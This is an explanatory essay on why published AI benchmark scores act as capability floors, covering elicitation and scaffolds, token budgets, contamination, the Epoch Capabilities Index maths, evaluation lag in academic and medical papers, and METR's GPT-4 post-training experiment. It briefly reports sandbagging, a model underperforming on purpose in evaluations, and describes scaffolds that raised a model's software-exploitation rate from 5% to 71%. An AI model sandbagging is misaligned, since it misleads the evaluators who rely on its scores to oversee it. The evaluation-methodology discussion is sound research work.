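# Benchmark results as capability floors: why published scores fall behind what AI can do

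## What a benchmark score shows and when it is a lower bound

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software or a simulated computer network to break into, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model completes. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers and regulators use them to judge how far AI has come. But a score records only what one model did in one set-up on one date. Later models often do better, and so does the same model with better tools or more computing power. That is why a score can be read as a capability floor, a lower bound on what a model, or AI in general, can do. Whether it is one depends on how the testers got the score and whose ability the reader wants to know about.

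### What goes into a score

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (word pieces) and scores every possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions of the test, including the rule for picking a token from those scores, the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's first message, and any tools the model can call. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A tester can't observe this directly and has to infer it from how the model performs under one choice of background conditions.

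Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing power. On long tasks, much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act in many steps. ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR, wrote in its elicitation guidelines that a model should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and read the output, and manage tasks too long to fit in the text it can take in at once. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score and what it could score with better elicitation.

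Compute affects a benchmark score mainly through the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count the input, the output and the model's written reasoning against this budget. They put typical published budgets at about 16,000 tokens for HealthBench (clinical questions), 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and 1 million for FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics). Their own experiments allowed 5 to 30 million. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a correct solution scores zero, the same as a model that cannot start the problem.

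Scoring rules vary too. Software benchmarks mostly run automatic tests and give all-or-nothing credit, while HealthBench gives partial credit against rubrics that physicians designed. Many testers accept only one answer per attempt, but McFadyen and colleagues accepted up to 999 and, in one version of the experiment, told the model after each answer whether it was right. The date of the test also limits which models and tools the testers could have chosen.

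### Why success and failure count differently

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but never upper bounds. Their paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI. They reason that completing a task conclusively shows that a model can do it, but a failure may come from either the model or the set-up, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

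One set-up in which a model does a task is enough to show that it can do the task, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every possible set-up, including those nobody has tried.

Barnett and Thiergart's example is GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, one class of flaw. With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The 5% score had understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do by a factor of twenty.

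ARC Evals sorts failures by how easily a tester can remove them. A small fix removes "spurious" failures on nearly any task. These include cases where a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. ARC Evals advises testers to fix every spurious failure before they report a score, and to accept the real failures that remain after an honest effort to remove them.

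A failure can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability, though Barnett and Thiergart say it is not strong evidence by itself. If a tester has fixed the bugs, tried several scaffolds and raised the budget until the score stopped rising, a remaining failure makes it less likely that the model has the ability. How much less depends on how hard the tester tried. ARC Evals asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests that a second team then try to improve it. That seems a sensible standard, though ARC Evals described its guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by them. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a score can also stop rising because of a limit on turns or time. A model might also underperform on purpose, which Barnett and Thiergart call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*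 (2026) similarly concludes that results depend so heavily on the examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

A benchmark score is a lower bound only for tasks like the ones in the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that real work does not come from a standard set.

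### Three claims that one score can support

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test in March. A reader might draw any of three conclusions. The first is that this model can score at least 40% with the best set-up (the model floor). The second is that the best AI publicly available in March could score at least 40% (the frontier floor, named after "frontier model", the term for the most capable public model at a given date). The third is that AI in any later year will be able to score at least 40% (the later-AI floor). People often conflate these conclusions, but each depends on different assumptions.

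A score sets a floor for the model only if the successes are real, and luck is the simplest reason they might not be. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that pure guessing gets 25% on questions with four options. A model that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest would score 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 40%, so half of its apparent floor comes from guessing. In a small sample, a model may also score a little above its average by luck.

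Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect. It can be deliberate, or it can happen because developers collect web text in bulk. The model may then recite an answer that it could not have worked out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says contamination makes scores systematically overstate ability, with documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose it. A contaminated score is not a lower bound on ability, and flaws in the test itself can have the same effect, as they did with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

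Wrong answer keys can also push a score down, which leaves it a lower bound on what a model can do, but one that is too low. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models.

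If a tested model was publicly available in March, a floor on its ability is, almost by definition, also a floor on what the best public AI could do in March. "Best" here means best at the given task, and a specialist may beat the model with the highest overall rating. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

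The floor that a published score sets for frontier AI may be far below what the best models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) separates three causes of this gap: the tested model was old, it was a cheaper version of a better one, or the paper did not report settings such as tools and reasoning modes. Academic papers often test models that others have already surpassed. Gringras and Salahshoor note that this does not make the papers' conclusions false. A stronger model might fail the same test, but it would have to be tested to find out.

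For a score to be a lower bound on what later AI can do, the ability must also survive. This condition is easy to meet for AI in general, because it is enough that someone can still run the old model or that a newer one matches it. For a particular product line, it has to be checked, because a successor can be worse at something. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on a test of general assistant tasks called GAIA, some of the most recent models had become worse at giving higher confidence to their correct answers than to their wrong ones.

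A model's score is a less informative floor for the best AI of its time than for the model itself, and less informative still for later AI. A score of 40% shows that later AI can score at least 40%, but the 60% that the model missed doesn't show what later AI will miss. A claim such as "AI cannot do this", written years ago about one model, relies on those misses.

### How much progress a score can hide

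A floor can be correct and still be nearly useless, if large changes in ability barely move the score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to say how large this effect is. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, so that models which never took the same test become comparable. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. It rests on a logistic curve:

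p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score, C the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Steepness sets how fast the score rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but steepnesses of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

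To find how much score a small gain in ability buys, differentiate p with respect to C. The derivative is a·exp(−a(C − D)) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))². Since 1 − p equals exp(−a(C − D)) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))), this simplifies to

dp/dC = a·p(1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0291 at a score of 97% or 3%. The same small improvement in a model therefore raises a score of 50% about 8.6 times as much as it raises a score of 97% or 3%.

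If a series of models starts at 3% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and each model gains five ECI points over the last, the formula gives scores of 3%, 8%, 20%, 42%, 67%, 85%, 94% and 98%. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, although ability rises by the same amount at every step. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. On the nearly solved test, such a doubling could raise the score only from 94% to 98%.

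Very hard tests similarly hide progress at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues observe that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to show where the curve bends.

*a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reverses the calculation to estimate how precisely a score measures ability. In its worked example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within 4. Those figures assume that random scatter in scores is the same everywhere on the curve. Epoch AI's current method assumes that the scatter shrinks towards the ends, in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p). Precision then falls by a factor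 of about 2.9 between 50% and 97%, compared with 8.6 if the scatter is constant. Precision still falls towards the ends under either assumption, and Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions: the leading models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest observed in practice. That ceiling may be below 100%, because even a perfect model loses marks where the answer key is wrong. When the leading models cluster at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model can end.

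Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. A value near 1 means that the scores of the top models are too close to tell apart. By this measure, they found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. The index can also be near 1 when the top scores are close together but low, so a high value does not by itself prove that models have solved the test.

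The logistic model is a simplification, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. They defend it because it fits the data well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that equal steps on the ECI are equal only because the modelling assumptions make them so. That is fair, so "8.6 times less" holds on this scale and perhaps not on another. The flattening at both ends does not depend on the choice of scale, because no score can go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the index, like the benchmarks it combines, will rate models too highly if developers tune them to particular benchmarks.

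### Best performance and reliable performance

A floor on what a model can do at its best is different from a floor on what it does every time. If a model succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task, then given four attempts it succeeds at least once 99.99% of the time, but on all four only 66% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

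Agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, also have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. The measure is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. All the models had low consistency, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases.

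Which of the two floors matters depends on the use. An attacker who can try a hundred times and immediately see what worked needs only one success, and so does a mathematician with a program that checks proofs. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs nearly every run to succeed. Harding and Sharadin include reliability in their definition of a capability, so they would not say a model has one because of a single lucky run. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with preventing catastrophe, and for that purpose one real success is already a warning. Reliability also depends on the set-up. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give quite different results.

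## Academic papers that test superseded models

By the time researchers have tested a model, written up the results and published them in a journal, the developer has usually released a newer model. Evaluation lag is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Several teams measured it in 2026, and for journal articles the typical lag was more than a year. It is harder to say how far these studies understate what current models can do, and whether newer models would have changed the findings.

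### Distance to the best available model

Age in days is a crude measure, because a year-old model may be nearly as good as the newest one or far worse. Gringras and Salahshoor instead measured how far the tested models lagged in ability. For an audit posted in May 2026 and revised in September, they searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding or education. An AI model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) read the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked a sample by hand. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the most capable model tested with that of the best public model at the time of the test.

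The median gap between the tested model and the best model was 10.45 ECI points, across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap represents roughly ten months of progress. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of five points to one doubling of the time horizon, the best model could handle tasks about four times as long as the tested model could.

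To calculate the gap, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know when each test took place, but only 877 (18%) of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search included a test date. For all the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure.

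The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed delay. Each row uses the stated date where a paper gives one.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth of the gap per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Papers with stated test dates may differ from the rest, because authors who record when they ran a test may also choose their models more carefully. Dates appeared in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers. But the 180-day assumption probably also makes the headline figure too large. Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it is about the median time from submission to publication, which in effect assumes that researchers run their tests on the day they submit. Researchers actually run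 them earlier, when frontier models were less capable. Assuming a one-year delay reduces the gap to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates.

10.45 points is probably too high an estimate of how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests. The gap on publication day is larger than that, because the frontier keeps moving while a paper is in preparation and review. Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the average model tested in each month's papers with that month's frontier. This gap was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 in April 2026.

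The size of the gap also depends on which model "ChatGPT" refers to. In 1,897 of the papers, the main model was listed as "ChatGPT" with no version, and the audit counts these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If they had instead used the best OpenAI model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned mention gives a median of 7.49 points. The full text of 189 of these papers did name a model, which was closer to the frontier than assumed in 119 of them and further away in none. The gap stayed positive under every assumption tested, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15 points.

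On the main assumptions, the gap between tested models and the frontier grew by 4.07 points a year, because tested models improved only about two-thirds as fast. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. In 2023 the most common model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 was already available and scored 12.63 points higher. By 2024 many researchers had moved to GPT-4, which was still close to the best. The frontier then advanced faster than researchers changed models, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, was the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

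### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor separately track the use of older models, cheaper models and unreported settings. For cheaper models, they measure "tier lag", the gap between the tested model and a stronger one in the same family that was already on sale. Testing GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o is an example. They compare only models released within 90 days of each other.

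The median tier lag is 12.63 points in the 4,014 papers where it applies, but it could not have been zero or negative because the audit includes a paper in this group only if a stronger sibling existed. The median also depends heavily on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger sibling was GPT-4, and the audit dates the two 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, just outside the audit's limit, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54. Many people would in any case call GPT-3.5 an older model than GPT-4, not a cheaper version of it.

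There is more direct evidence that papers omit settings. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and it can change results a great deal. Among papers that tested such a model, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts reported whether the model had any. Describing the prompting strategy is an older habit in the field and was much more common (71.9%). Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

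To show how such shortfalls might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor work through an example on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. They start with Claude Opus 4.6 in a strong set-up, which scored 80.8%, and apply nine downgrades in turn. Each downgrade has a factor, the fraction of the score that survives it. The factor is 0.90 for losing the reasoning mode, 0.88 for moving to a lower tier, 0.53 for a weaker scaffold and 0.69 for losing tools. These four multiply to 0.29, and the other five bring the product down to about 0.12:

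80.8% × 0.123 ≈ 9.9%

By this estimate, a poorly equipped test would measure about an eighth of what the best system could do. Small losses compound, so nine losses of 5% leave 63% of the score, and nine losses of 10% leave 39%. Both the 0.12 and the final set-up's score of 9.9% are calculated, not measured. Three of the nine factors come from published scores on the benchmark, and the authors estimated the other six from the nearest comparisons they could find.

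The factors are also confounded, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. Isolating the effect of a scaffold would require testing the same model with a good scaffold and a poor one. The scaffold factor of 0.53 comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the drop comes from the model. Three other factors include changes of model: from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 for reasoning, from Opus 4 to 3.7 Sonnet for tier, and from 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o for tools. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but a good scaffold is partly a way of giving a model tools.

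The surviving fraction also depends on the benchmark. If the strong set-up scored 99% on an easy test and the weak one 95%, the fraction would be 0.96, with the same models and the same downgrades. Because a ratio of scores is not a ratio of abilities, "12% of frontier ability" means little outside the test that produced it.

### From one model to "AI"

Readers who know which model a paper tested can allow for the model's age. Many abstracts make this difficult by stating conclusions about "AI" or "large language models" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do so (95% confidence interval: 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds that an abstract generalises rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

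The estimate corrects for mistakes by the AI model that read the abstracts. The model labelled about 42% of them as general claims. Compared with human labels, it identified only about 75% of the general claims and wrongly labelled about 5% of the specific ones as general. If x is the true share of general claims, the expected share labelled general is 0.75x + 0.05(1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.42 gives x ≈ 0.53, close to the published estimate. The estimate also depends on which human labels are used. It is 50.2% with one coder's labels alone and 58.6% with the other's.

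Some of these general claims are well founded, since the audit counts any study that draws conclusions about "AI", whether it tested ten leading models or one old one. Old models are a much bigger problem for papers that report what AI can't do, because another model may succeed where the tested one failed. If an old model succeeds, the paper has still shown that AI can do the task.

Negative papers do not seem to test weaker models than positive ones do. Such a gap could arise because weak models fail more often or because sceptics don't bother with the best ones. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the hypothesis that it exists, but their data did not support it. After allowing for field, year and journal, negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than positive ones, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Journal articles on their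 own showed a small difference in the hypothesised direction and arXiv preprints a larger one in the opposite direction, but Gringras and Salahshoor ran 14 such comparisons without correcting for their number. Both kinds of paper lag behind the frontier, but the lag undermines negative findings more.

More precise wording can often fix the problem. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". Both sentences describe the same experiment, but the second also covers models that did not exist when the researchers ran it.

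### How much of the delay is peer review

Peer review could explain why published papers test superseded models, since journals often take months to assess a manuscript. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, tested this by splitting a model's age at publication into the time before and after the journal received the manuscript. The study covers 1,845 publications, most of them journal articles, from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard. Where a paper tested several models, Gabashvili used the newest.

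The newest model each paper tested had a median age of 474 days at publication, or nearly 16 months. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because most of the models in question had only just come out. The oldest cases kept getting older, and in a tenth of the 2026 papers the newest model was at least 1,295 days old, about three and a half years.

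The share of publications that appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% by 2026. This share is less informative than the models' ages, because it counts any later model in the same line as a successor, whether or not it does better on the task in the paper. When developers release models every few months, almost any journal article will miss at least one release, even if its authors and editors work quickly.

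Across the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Of the 538 articles whose model had a known successor, 494 (92%) were published after the successor's release. Journals had also received 398 of those 494 (80.6%) after the release, so publishing every article on the day it was received would have lowered the share only from 92% to 74%.

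The most out-of-date papers also fell behind mainly before submission, rather than while journals were processing them. Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models for their year with the quarter that had the newest. Models in the first group were on average 719 days older at publication, and 606 of those days (84%) had built up before submission.

Faster review at the publishing journal would therefore help only a little. Peer review at other journals may still add to the delay, because many manuscripts go to several journals before one accepts them. The recorded submission date is when the final journal received the paper, so months of review and rejection elsewhere count as time before submission. Gabashvili's dates don't separate those months from the time researchers spent choosing a model, running the tests and writing. Only about a third of the journal articles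 had a recorded submission date.

Gabashvili found that the median age of the models tested was 218 days in new preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review, and 299 days in manuscripts that journals had just received. If review were the whole problem, the two figures should be about the same. After adjustment for year and for how the study had found each paper, the preprints' models were about 109 days younger on average, which suggests that people who post preprints work faster or choose newer models. However, the difference was no longer significant in a fuller statistical model, and the preprints and articles were not versions of the same papers.

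Even a recent preprint may test only old models. Iacono examined 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, choosing them for variety, so the figures describe only that collection. The median age of the newest model tested was 56 days for the 14 preprints and 395 days for the 25 journal articles. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old.

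Authors can shorten the lag by adding a newer model before they submit or while they revise. A few may already do so. In 11 of the 556 articles with a submission date, the newest model tested came out after the journal received the manuscript, although errors in the recorded dates could also explain this.

### Medicine

Medicine has the most thorough measurements of this lag, and its papers are among the most likely to influence decisions about people. Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026), in the *Journal of Endourology*, analysed 5,343 medical publications that named a generative AI model. According to Gabashvili's report of their results, the newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in Gabashvili's own collection had the same median. The two studies draw on much the same literature,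 so the match is more a check on the method than independent evidence.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) tracked the lag over time in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 and could calculate a lag for 5,775 of them. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of that period to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) at the end.

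Some of this increase would happen even if nobody's habits changed. A model family with no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter, so researchers who stay with it fall further behind. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached almost 11 quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so medical researchers' moves to newer models offset 56% of the expected growth (1 − 0.329/0.753).

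The lag was greatest in randomised trials, which are supposed to provide the strongest evidence. The median trial tested a model that was seven quarters (21 months) old, while the median preprint tested one that was one quarter old. After adjustment for publication date, models in randomised trials were 4.62 quarters older than those in ordinary empirical studies, and models in reviews were 3.51 quarters older. Models in preprints and in head-to-head comparisons were each about 1.1 quarters newer. The estimate for trials is based on only 58 papers and depends on the method. A regression on averages instead of medians gave a difference of 1.57 quarters, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

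Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag because of the models their designers choose, not because trials take long. They point out that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating (mostly GPT-3.5 or unversioned ChatGPT), compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still getting releases, trials lagged no more than other designs.

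This argument is weaker than it looks. The study assigns each paper the latest version of the named model family that was available at publication. Suppose a trial tested GPT-4 in early 2023, a preprint tested the newest GPT-4 version in mid-2024, and both came out in the same month. The method gives them the same lag, so it could hardly detect a difference between study designs that used the same model family. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when that was a normal choice, then took two years, would appear to have chosen a discontinued model, so the method can't distinguish slow research from a poor choice of model. The comparison also includes only 22 trials and, as the study acknowledges, does not rule out an effect of duration.

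Their practical suggestion, which does not depend on the argument, is that a trial could fix its procedure in advance but leave the model replaceable, so that researchers test the best model available when recruitment starts. Trials could also report more about what they tested. Half of the randomised trials that named a model gave no version, date or setting in the title or abstract that would identify it, against 17% of comparative evaluations.

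### Whether a newer model would change the finding

Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A careful test of an old model remains good evidence about that model. They did not repeat any of the experiments they collected.

How fast a finding ages depends on what it is about. Iacono distinguishes the age of the model from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and tools have changed. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can or can't do something may go out of date with a single release. Findings about how models fail age less predictably, because the same kinds of error may persist after the overall score rises. Findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot or how a hospital fits one into its routine, tend to last longer. Iacono has not tested this proposal, but it seems a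 sensible guide to which old papers need checking.

A single model release can change benchmark scores enough to matter. In OpenAI figures that Iacono collects, GPT-5.6 scored 5.8 to 15.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks, including 11 points higher on a professional version of HealthBench. OpenAI may also have changed the prompts and tools between tests. If an old score was close to an important threshold, such as a pass mark, a current model could easily score on the other side of it.

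The direct way to check whether a published result still holds is to run the same test on a newer model. Of the 40 papers in Iacono's collection, 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a newer version available, but only three had clearly repeated some of their work on a successor. A fourth had added a later model as an extra check.

A good rerun includes the old model. If a new team gets a higher score with a new model, the improvement could come from the model, better prompts or more generous marking. Running both models in the same set-up separates the model's effect from the others, but this is possible only while the old model is available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up retirement dates for the 50 models that biomedical abstracts named most often. In 42% of 8,931 cases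 where a paper used one of these models, the developer had withdrawn the model by the time of publication or planned to do so within the next two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. OpenAI set October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4, the most used model.

This problem is smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but they accounted for only 12% of the cases. For the rest, Wolfrath and colleagues ask journals to require the exact version name. A later team would then at least know which model produced the original result, even if they could no longer run it.

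## GPT-4 after release: gains from further training, tools and prompting

A published score can fall behind even without a new model, because people find ways to get more from existing ones. Most of the computing for a language model goes into its first training run, which teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, and developers often continue this work after release. In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much OpenAI's GPT-4 gained from post-training and better scaffolds. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the experiment isolates these gains unusually well because every agent in its main series used the same base model.

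### METR's experiment

METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the weight, including GAIA's assistant questions, hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, and rough numerical estimates. Another 36% was coding and work on computer systems, such as repairing a broken server or keeping a program running while a second program tried to shut it down. The rest was two easy hacking exercises and one machine-learning experiment.

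METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents, and believed that none were in GPT-4's training data. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point.

The first agent was the base model in a simple scaffold that let it run Bash and Python commands. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so METR added a short demonstration to its prompt. The second and third agents used the same scaffold with GPT-4's initial release version and its June 2023 update. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for chat messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and finally added a reward model. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4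 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings to rate possible actions. At each step in this final agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the reward model chose one.

The base model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points), the June 2023 version 30% (±6), and the agent with all the tools and the reward model 38% (±6). METR gives the gain from the base model to the June version as 26 points, although the rounded scores differ by 25. This gain is about as large as the one METR's full agent made when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, so the base model's score understated what GPT-4 could do by roughly a generation of models.

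The second gain, of 8 points, was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. Percentage points also understate how much larger the first gain was. On a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, going from 5% to 30% takes about six times as much extra ability as going from 30% to 38%, but is only about three times as many points.

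METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, others cannot easily make it dramatically more capable, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It is easier to lower a model's score through the choice of scaffold. METR ran two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model.

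METR says its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because METR chose tasks whose difficulty would separate its agents. For some task families, it first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success. A test with a wider range of difficulty might show smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have raised the 5%.

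The estimates may be too low, partly because dangerous tasks could be further from what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 (train it a little further) only through OpenAI's public interface, without full access to the weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations, and put less work into its GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. If those agents could have done better, the improvement between generations was smaller than METR measured, and post-training improved GPT-4 by more than one generation.

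The weak prompts inflate the first gain. Limited access and untried techniques reduced the second, and a determined team could probably have added more than 8 points to the June version.

It is debatable whether post-training revealed abilities that the base model already had or taught it new ones. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, each version of GPT-4 is a different model, because training changes the function that scores the next token. The distinction matters little when interpreting the 5% score, which was a floor for the base model and far below the performance of the versions OpenAI built from it.

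### Compute-equivalent gain

METR's gains are in percentage points on its own tasks, which makes them hard to compare with gains on other tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. To calculate it, take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement. The gain is the ratio of the two:

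compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is a verifier, a model that rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the one it rates highest. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a verifier outscored a version with 175 billion parameters without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved the score more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

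Where they had no such pair of models, Davidson and colleagues interpolated. On another mathematics test, 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from the better verifier is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

They sort enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

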